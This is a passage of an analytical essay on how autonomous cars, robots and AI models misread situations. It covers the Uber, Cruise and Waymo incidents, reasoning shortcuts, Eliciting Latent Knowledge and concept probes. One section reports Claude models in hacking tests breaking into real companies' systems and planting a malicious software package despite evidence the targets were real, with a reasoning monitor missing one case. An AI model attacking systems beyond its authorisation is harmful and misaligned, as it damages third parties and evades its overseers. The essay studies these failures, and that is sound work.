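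The software predicted a path for each object it detected, and its rule was to change course or slow down if that path crossed the car's own. The prediction depended heavily on how the software labelled the object. It generally assumed that anything labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

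| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
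| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, early enough to stop, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as something that had only just appeared, although she had been walking across the road the whole time.

The software also did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could recognise pedestrians anywhere, according to the more detailed description in the NTSB report, although another passage attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk. If the software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian and kept that label, it might still have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross.

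Uber could have foreseen this case. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered it. But the software had no way to represent a person crossing mid-block.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. By the end of the delay, the car could not avoid the collision, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Instead, it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system prevented the collision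 in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the labels, as the probable cause. She was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to stop. The NTSB also listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

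The crash made the failure obvious, and the log helped explain it. The labels changed so often that anyone who read them would have been suspicious. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delays emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that it would work in other situations, because Uber already knew what the software had to handle. Keeping the earlier positions is probably the most useful change, since it can help even when the label is wrong.

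### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her too, stopped, then drove on for 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Koopman (2024), who used both reports to study the accident, Cruise published them together, with parts of Exponent's 86 pages blacked out.

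After a collision, the taxi could either stop where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on the kind of collision it detected. The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. But it then labelled its own frontal collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

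Exponent also found that the taxi had incorrectly located both the woman and itself (Roy, 2024, *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*). Her legs were in view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, but most of her body was not (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi's left wheel ran over her before the taxi first stopped.

Pulling over is sensible after a scrape between two cars, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. But pulling over is dangerous if someone is under the car, and the taxi's rule used the type of collision as a proxy for whether someone was. The taxi had been tracking a person just before the impact and then lost her. A rule against moving until it had located everyone it had just been tracking would probably have kept it still, even though it had misclassified the collision.

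Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November. In its investigation of Cruise, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quotes the company as saying that the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", and that a taxi with the updated software would have stayed where it was.

Unlike the collision, the dragging was not immediately obvious to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the department gave was the company's failure to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the accident, that the taxi had pulled forward. In several meetings with officials, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports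 that transmission problems prevented some of them from seeing that part and that Cruise's staff did not mention it aloud. An accurate, independent record of the accident was therefore of little use to those officials. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop and stay stopped until the signals end. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a media report that a driverless Waymo taxi had broken a rule like this in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The agency had only one report, but it thought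 there had probably been other incidents because Waymo's taxis were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The taxis had stopped, or were stopping, for the bus. But the software also had a rule against obstructing "priority vehicles", which included school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software then sometimes treated a taxi as obstructing the bus and drove it on to clear the bus's path.

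The bus was waiting for children, not for the taxi. A better school bus detector would not have solved the problem, because recognising a school bus could trigger both rules, and the wrong one took priority. Under the law, what the taxi must do depends on the bus's lights and stop arm, and the bus's likely next move is irrelevant until the lights are off and the arm is retracted.

Waymo says its engineers found the fault that October while investigating a rise in such incidents. It updated all the affected taxis between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It was aware of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had its own record from cameras on its buses. A NHTSA official cited 19 incidents from the district's letter when asking Waymo about a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's lawyer wrote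 that five of them had happened after Waymo sent the district a letter on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the recall.

One of the later incidents had a different cause, a wrong label supplied by a human. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The taxi sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, although the question had a clear answer and the taxi had been right to stop. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped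 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, does not yet explain the worker's answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)), but it has kept the total number confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and the inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

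### Anthropic's hacking tests

Anthropic tests its Claude language models on hacking exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. In four incidents, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic analysed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026.

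The moral rule was roughly "do not attack anyone's systems without permission". Whether it applied depended on two facts: whether a system was real and whether its owner had authorised the attack. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on.

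Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the preceding events, and they were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but tended to discount it in the middle of the task.

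Anthropic also edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, it had noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. This suggests that the belief in a simulation was not the only cause of its actions.

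Anthropic found three of the four incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and disclosed them on 30 July. That review missed some runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A much broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. These figures exclude a case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes that case from the four incidents.

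In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check whether a language model complied with a rule given what it believed. An inspector could read the list of statements that the ethical governor used to evaluate its rules. A language model's written reasoning is not such a list, and the model may act on something it never writes down.

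Software that monitors a model's reasoning can have the same problem. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this type on the incidents, and it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. Other monitors, which can block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

### Would a better classifier have helped?

The four cases involve different failures, and more accurate labels would have prevented only some of them.

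| Case | Main failure | Would a more accurate classifier have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Missing category: a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk | Possibly, if it had labelled her a pedestrian early and kept the label |
| Cruise | Wrong label: "side impact" | Probably, because the correct label would have led to an emergency stop |
| Waymo, 2025 | Rule keyed to the wrong fact: whether the taxi was in the bus's way | No, because the taxi had already stopped for the bus |
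| Claude Mythos 5 | Discounted evidence that its surroundings were real | Probably not, because other copies could usually interpret the same evidence |

These types of failure overlap. Uber's software lacked a category and also used wrong labels, and Cruise's rule depended on the type of collision when the important fact was where the woman was. Distinguishing the types still helps in choosing a repair. Uber could add a category and Waymo could change which rule took priority, but Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in its training data. It did find that newer models showed less of it and that more alignment training reduced it.

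Almost none of these failures had to do with open texture. It was clear that Herzberg was a person, that the woman in San Francisco was under the taxi, and that the bus's stop arm was out. The closest thing to an undefined term was the scope of Anthropic's exercise, which the instructions could have stated in a sentence. Hart would have placed these cases in the settled core. But they don't show that undefined terms rarely cause trouble, since investigators usually get involved when people already agree that something has gone wrong. If a care robot stiffened its arm under a resident and nobody could agree whether it had taken hold of her, there would probably be no investigation.

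### Incidents are not error rates

Nobody can calculate from the incidents alone how often these systems misread a situation, because an error usually comes to light only if it hurts someone, a camera records it or a search happens to find it. Uber's software may have relabelled many other pedestrians who never stepped into a car's path. Dividing the errors by the 50,000 trips along the route would not give a useful rate, because the calculation needs the number of times somebody crossed in front of a car. Unnecessary braking is also hard to count because it rarely leads to an investigation, although Uber's fear of it helped to shape the design that failed.

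Most of Waymo's school bus incidents came after the fix, but the fix may still have made them much less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA's new inquiry opened almost a year later. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the two months before the fix and 60 in the twelve months after. Most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 5. It is also possible that the rate did not improve at all. Settling the question would require the confidential totals, the date of each incident and the number of stopped school buses the taxis met in each period.

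Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said he is confident that its taxis are safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). The bus cameras could help test this because they also record human drivers. But a fair comparison would require counting how often the taxis and human drivers each met a stopped bus. The morning when five other vehicles passed the same bus as the taxi is only one encounter.

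Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July warning that its incidents were isolated and not part of a controlled comparison. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives about one in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That test was designed to resemble the worst case, and its surroundings really were simulated. Neither set of figures gives the chance that a model will attack a real system the next time somebody leaves a test connected to the internet.

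## How can anyone tell that a learned concept means what its name says?

People discovered the errors at Uber, Cruise and Waymo because a car did something wrong. But a network can learn the wrong meaning for "pedestrian" and still act correctly every time, so nobody has a reason to check what it learned until the rules change.

Suppose a driverless car follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its engineers train a network to report both, but they label each training scene only with whether the car should have stopped. The network ends up reporting "red light" for either one. The car still stops whenever it should, so nothing in the training corrects the mistake. The engineers then use the same network in an ambulance, whose rule allows it to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. During an emergency, a woman steps off the kerb and the network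 reports a red light and no pedestrian. The ambulance drives on, which breaks the rule even though the network's report satisfied it.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use the ambulance to explain reasoning shortcuts, in which a model learns the wrong meanings for its symbols but still produces the right outputs in training.

### Why the right actions leave the meanings open

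The systems in question are "neuro-symbolic", which means that a neural network handles perception and a logical program handles the rules. They have four parts:

- the input x, such as an image from a dashboard camera
- the concepts c, a list of statements such as "pedestrian" that the network marks true or false
- the knowledge K, which is the rule
- the label y, which is the action, here "stop" or "go"

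The network turns x into c, and a fixed reasoning step β uses K to turn c into y. Let g be the list of statements that are true of the scene. Training data usually includes only x and y, because marking every concept in every image is expensive, so the network has to learn c from the actions alone.

The table shows three ways it could do so. Each column gives the concepts the network would report.

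| Really there | Right action | Intended meanings | Swapped | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian | Stop | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Red light | Stop | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Both | Stop | Both | Both | Red light |

All three give the right action in every row, and there are many more like them. Let α be the assignment that takes what is really there to what the network reports. It fits the training data if

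β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g that occurs in the data. "Neither" has to stay "neither", because no other report leads to "go". Each of the other three situations can become any of the three reports that lead to "stop", so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments fit, and 26 of them are wrong.

The care robot's rule is much worse in this respect. It forbids one combination of "person", "hold" and "consent" and permits the other seven. If a single network learned all three concepts only from the verdicts "permitted" and "forbidden", 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments would fit those verdicts, even if the training data included every combination. Good behaviour in training is therefore poor evidence about what the concepts mean. The network won't necessarily learn a wrong assignment, though, since networks find some patterns easier to learn than others.

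A shortcut also makes the tools people would use to check the machine unreliable. If the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will mention a red light that isn't there. An engineer could correctly prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would apply only to whatever the network labels a pedestrian.

### How often networks take the shortcut

In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues began with two tasks so small that the training data could cover every case. In one, a network had to report three bits, and a program computed whether the number of 1s was odd. In the other, the network had to read two handwritten digits, and the program added them. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. Every model had learned a shortcut on the bit task, and between 83% and 100% had on the digit task.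 Complete data did not help, because 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 have the same sum and a network that reads both digits at once can swap them.

The next test used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four actions. It tested DeepProbLog, a system which guarantees that its actions follow from its concepts under the traffic rules. DeepProbLog's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 when both are perfect, was 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score, because some concepts are also hard to detect in these images. Even a network trained directly on labelled concepts scored only 60.3. The gap of about 21 points between the two concept scores is a better guide than the low score itself to what went wrong when the network learned from actions alone.

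The real scenes did not include a test of a new rule, but Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built one from computer-generated traffic scenes in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They trained five kinds of model under the ordinary rules, then tested them under rules that let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. The table gives the models' F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

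| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Model built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The first two rows are the most informative because those systems take their rules as a separate input, so an engineer can replace the rules and keep the concepts. Their scores then fall by 0.18 and 0.10. The other three learn from data how to get from concepts to an action, so their scores fall partly because they had learned the old rules. The concept scores of the last two are also less reliable, because Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract the concepts from inside the networks afterwards, which can add noise. CLIP is a model trained on images and captions. The concept bottleneck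 model, the only one trained on some labelled concepts, had the best concept scores. It also had the worst action scores, probably because it combines its concepts too simply for these rules.

Researchers can sometimes predict where shortcuts will occur. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits and observed 94 shortcuts. All of them occurred where the product of the digits was zero, which makes sense because if one digit is 0, the other can be anything without changing the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 had the role of zero, all the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead.

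Engineers can therefore check a rule for shortcuts before they train anything. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program that counts the shortcuts a task allows. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat the problem as a constraint puzzle and check whether it has exactly one solution. They trace shortcuts to symmetries, such as being able to swap "pedestrian" and "red light" in the stopping rule. But Xu found that their definition of a symmetry does not directly fit benchmarks whose concepts take different sets of values, such as colours and sizes. On one such benchmark, the most obvious workaround made it look as if symmetry failed to explain 91% of the pairs of solutions, when it actually explained all of them. Xu also proved that deciding whether a rule has any symmetry of this kind is coNP-complete even for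 a restricted class of rules, so no known method is fast for every large rule.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. On the real driving scenes, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Labelling did not help with the concepts for turning left, because annotators had often marked those concepts as absent when the correct action required them.

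In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview dated August 2026, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues warn that a flexible enough network can fit every labelled combination of concepts and still get the unlabelled ones wrong. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination. Xu found that one of the 21 driving concepts, "road clear", follows from four others, but the remaining 20 still allow over a million combinations.

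A version that takes less work is to label a few typical examples of each concept and have the network classify new images by their similarity to these. This works if the network represents images of the same concept similarly, which is plausible for red lights but much less so for consent, since consent can be a nod, a sentence or an outstretched arm. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), existing versions also need a hand-designed training objective for each new task.

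Training a model on a second task with a different rule can help it separate concepts that it confuses when trained on the first alone. In the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog had a concept score of 0 when trained only to add digits, 37.6 when trained only to multiply them, and 99.8 when trained to do both.

The same idea would help the car. Suppose its engineers train it on the ordinary rule and the ambulance rule together, and tell it when there is an emergency. A lone red light then requires "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, while a pedestrian requires "stop" in both cases. Only four of the 27 assignments that fitted the ordinary rule fit both rules. One is correct, and the other three confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", which makes no difference to the action under either rule. But the engineers would need examples of ambulances meeting pedestrians, and they would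 have to think of the ambulance before anybody asked for one. An unsuitable second task may also leave dangerous shortcuts in place.

In a method called reconstruction, engineers add a second network that has to redraw the image from the concepts. If the first network has merged pedestrians with red lights, the second lacks the information to draw the right one, and the training penalises the error. If the first has consistently swapped them, the second can learn the swap and draw both correctly, so the mistake goes undetected. Redrawing a busy street is also hard, and in their overview Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for such scenes.

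When the digit-reading networks had to process each digit separately, the share of models with shortcuts fell to zero. A care robot could use a similar design, with "person" coming only from the camera, "hold" only from the force sensor and "consent" only from the microphone. If the training data also covered all eight combinations of these concepts, only one assignment of meanings would fit the rule. One of those combinations is a robot holding a person who has refused. Nobody should collect that data from residents, so actors or a simulator would have to supply it. The robot would also miss consent given by a nod. Separate inputs are not enough when the data have gaps. In another digit experiment, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and one system scored 99.3 for its sums but 0.2 for its digits.

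**Models that flag ambiguous concepts.** Another approach leaves the shortcuts in place and tries to make them visible. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, to choose the same actions but label concepts differently. One network might label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Their averaged predictions then have low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, because mislabelling a green light would lead to a wrong action. People can treat the low-confidence concepts with caution or prioritize them for labelling.

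An ordinary network cannot easily represent this kind of uncertainty, because it usually gives each concept its own independent probability. For a lone pedestrian, the output should be "either a pedestrian or a red light, 50% each, and certainly one of them". But independent probabilities of 0.5 also give "neither" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and "neither" means "go". Averaging several networks avoids this, as does a newer method that uses a single, more complicated network, but both take more computing. The overview reports that most neuro-symbolic systems are very confident about concepts they have got wrong.

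None of the remedies tested on the real driving scenes removed every shortcut. Researchers have not yet tested several other remedies, including training on multiple tasks, on those scenes.

### The limits of the theory

The overview also collects mathematical proofs about the problem. If the rules allow two different lists of concepts to lead to the same action, and the network is flexible enough, no amount of training data can guarantee that it learns the right concepts. Its error on concepts can be arbitrarily large even when its error on actions is zero.

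Any network that fits the actions perfectly has learned the intended concepts, provided that the count of shortcuts is zero and the reasoning step never rewards a network for hedging between concepts that lead to different actions. With limited data, the guarantees are weaker and cover fewer cases. One applies when the same network reads each of k separate parts of the input, such as k digits. It guarantees a concept error below ε only if the number of examples grows at least as fast as 1/εᵏ. With four parts, halving the guaranteed error takes at least 16 times as much data.

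The positive result assumes that the input determines which concepts apply. That holds for digits and traffic lights but often fails for moral predicates, because the sensors may miss the deciding fact or the term may be undefined for the case. So even a rule with no shortcuts would not guarantee that a network had learned what "consent" means.

### When the machine has its own model of the world

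In the driving example, engineers at least chose to include a concept called "pedestrian". Many newer robots instead learn a world model directly from video. The model represents a scene as a long list of unnamed numbers, so a rule about persons has nothing obvious to refer to.

Peter de Blanc described an early form of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. If the agent's goal is stated in terms of that ontology, the goal may no longer be defined when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Suppose a care robot's model has an entry for each resident, and its rule for protecting residents refers to those entries. If an update replaces this model with one that predicts images and has no entries for residents, the rule no longer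 refers to anyone, even if the robot now predicts the world better.

De Blanc suggested that the agent look for a mapping between the two models, possibly a probabilistic one, under which the new model's states change in response to the agent's actions much as the old model's states did. The agent then values each new state according to the old states that correspond to it. This is a sensible start, but it matches states by how they behave and not by what they mean. If two things behaved alike in the old model, the mapping could confuse them, much as the stopping rule allows a network to swap pedestrians and red lights.

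John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes the same difficulty between a person's model and a machine's, rather than between two models in one machine. Wentworth argues that people care about latent variables, things they infer but never observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. Suppose a machine shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures don't show. She may rank the two worlds equally because her answer depends only on the pictures, even though she would care enormously about the genocide if she knew of it.

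To follow a resident's values, a robot has to find the parts of its own model that correspond to the concepts in those values. There may be no exact match. Her idea of "being looked after" may combine several things that the robot's model keeps separate, and it may include false beliefs about the staff. Somebody then has to decide which part of the robot's model the phrase should refer to, and would still have to decide this if the model were better.

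### A reporter that says what people would believe

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in California, explained why training a machine to tell people what it has represented could fail. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has a world model that predicts what the cameras will show. Engineers add a "reporter", a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", and train it on cases where people can tell the right answer.

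Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates what the world model represents about the diamond into an answer. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers "no" and the second answers "yes".

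This has the same structure as a reasoning shortcut, since two meanings of "the diamond is in the vault" fit all the training data. Labelling the concept is the most reliable remedy for the car, but it doesn't help here because the labels come from the people who would be fooled. The same thing could happen with consent. If staff label videos of residents and mark every nod as agreement, a reporter trained on their labels may learn to predict what staff would say. It could answer "she consents" even if the robot's world model predicts that she will cry out when lifted.

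Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the honest reporter. They were looking for worst cases, and for each method they described one in which it would fail. Preferring simpler reporters, for example, would fail if predicting a person's beliefs were simpler than translating an unfamiliar world model. Their argument shows that good answers in training cannot rule out the second reporter, but not how often real training would produce one.

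### Reading concepts with probes

Researchers can also look inside a network without asking it anything. A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers. The usual kind is linear and computes

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

where z is the list of internal numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If such a simple formula can recover a concept, the network must already represent the information in an accessible form.

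Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, probed robot world models for two safety concepts, "overheated" and "spilled". In the first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone.

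A probe on the colour images alone nevertheless classified 87% of the test samples correctly, but overheating was rare. In related tests on the same task, about 90% of the samples were safe, so a probe that always output "safe" would have been right about 90% of the time. A fairer measure averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe samples, so that blind guessing scores 50%. On this measure, the colour probe scored 63% and the infrared probe 98%. Kim and colleagues also estimated that the colour camera removed about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating and the infrared camera about 80%. The arm had failed mostly because its sensors could not show the danger, and interpreting the colour images better would not have fixed that.

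The second task shows a different gap, between detecting an event and predicting it. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. A probe on the colour images detected spilled rice with 99% accuracy, so the concept "spilled" was clearly present. But the predicted risk was below 20% for over half of the movements that caused a spill, because the images did not show whether the bottle was full. When the robot also had a touch sensor in its finger, the predicted risk was that low for only one such movement. A rule against spilling has to apply before the rice leaves the bottle, so the robot needs to predict spills as well as detect them. Similarly, a probe might find that a world model registers a resident's pain accurately once she is hurt, which is too late for a rule against hurting her.

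### Why a good probe is not enough

A network may represent a concept perfectly and still not use it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four recent models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In each scene, they changed only the instruction, so that it named a different object within reach. In simulation, the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the models showed the same pattern with real robots.

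The two models that Jiang and colleagues probed still encoded the instruction, since a linear probe identified the requested object almost perfectly. The likely explanation resembles the one for the merged traffic concepts. Robot training data often pair each scene with one task, so a model can learn what to do from the scene and make little use of the words. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, one model still completed the original task 65% of the time in one set of simulated scenes.

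The near-perfect probe read the part of the network that processes the instruction, and the instruction names the object. The result therefore shows that the word survived inside the network, but not that the network had connected it to the right thing on the table. The experiments also concerned objects such as bottles of sauce, so they don't show that a robot would ignore a safety concept in the same way. They do show that "the model represents the refusal" and "the refusal stops the arm" are separate claims that need separate evidence.

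Researchers can test whether a concept guides action by changing it and seeing what the robot does. If a probe's weights w pick out "person", researchers can push the internal numbers z along w, so that the network represents a person who isn't there, and check whether the robot stops. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this method. It shows that an ideal vision-language-action model could represent physical quantities in a way that linear probes can read and that people could use to steer the model's actions. Experiments are needed to show whether real models come close enough to that ideal.

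Such a test would still not show what the concept means. If a car's network had merged pedestrians and red lights into one concept, raising its "red light" signal would make the car stop, as it should. The engineers would discover the mistake only by testing a scene, such as an emergency, in which a pedestrian and a red light call for different actions.

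## Do models trained on images and language close the gap?

Most of the systems described so far need a separate detector for each word in a rule, and somebody has to choose those words in advance. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text together, needs neither the separate detectors nor the preset list of words. Given a photograph and a sentence such as "this could hurt someone", it can estimate whether the sentence is true of the photograph. Nobody has to define "hurt" first, because the model has learned from its training data how people use the word.

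Unlike the labelling function L, which was limited to a fixed list of statements, a vision-language model works more like

V(image, sentence) = a number between 0 and 1

and the sentence can be almost anything. A nursing home could type in "this would embarrass a resident in front of visitors" and get a verdict the same afternoon. But like any classifier, V can only use what is in its input, so it will miss a refusal that a resident gave to the night nurse.

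In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws are in English, and "how the heck do you program that?" In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall this remark and point out that builders can now put the text of the rules at the start of a model's prompt.

### Rules written in English

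Google DeepMind had already tried this. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a large model that proposed tasks for a group of robots, based on what their cameras showed, and criticised its own proposals using a "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. People had written those rules by hand, and Sermanet and colleagues doubted that hand-written rules could cover enough of the rare dangers. They had models generate the rules instead:

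1. Pick a random frame from videos that mobile robots and people with head-mounted cameras recorded in homes and offices.
2. Ask Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro how to make the scene dangerous, for example by adding a small child or a chainsaw, and have an image generator draw the change.
3. Ask Gemini for several contexts, and for instructions that would have good, neutral or bad results in each. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler.
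4. Ask it for a rule that would prevent the bad results, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

A program then merges the rules into a shorter list, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. In the final stage, a model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures a human being. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, which is more sensible but harder to apply, because the robot has to compare harms.

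This automates what the programmer did by hand when she added clauses to the definition of a refusal. The process stops when the model produces no new suggestions, though it may still have missed some cases. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no perfect constitution exists. One of their generated lists requires the robot to get consent before performing any action, but the meaning of "consent" depends on whatever the model has learned about the word.

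### What the rules added

Sermanet and colleagues also turned the scenes into a test called ASIMOV. It includes text questions based on injury records from American emergency departments, and some ethical dilemmas. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels for whether an instruction is undesirable. The model gets the context, the instruction, a picture if there is one, and any rules. Its score is the percentage of its verdicts that match the human labels, and guessing scores about 50%.

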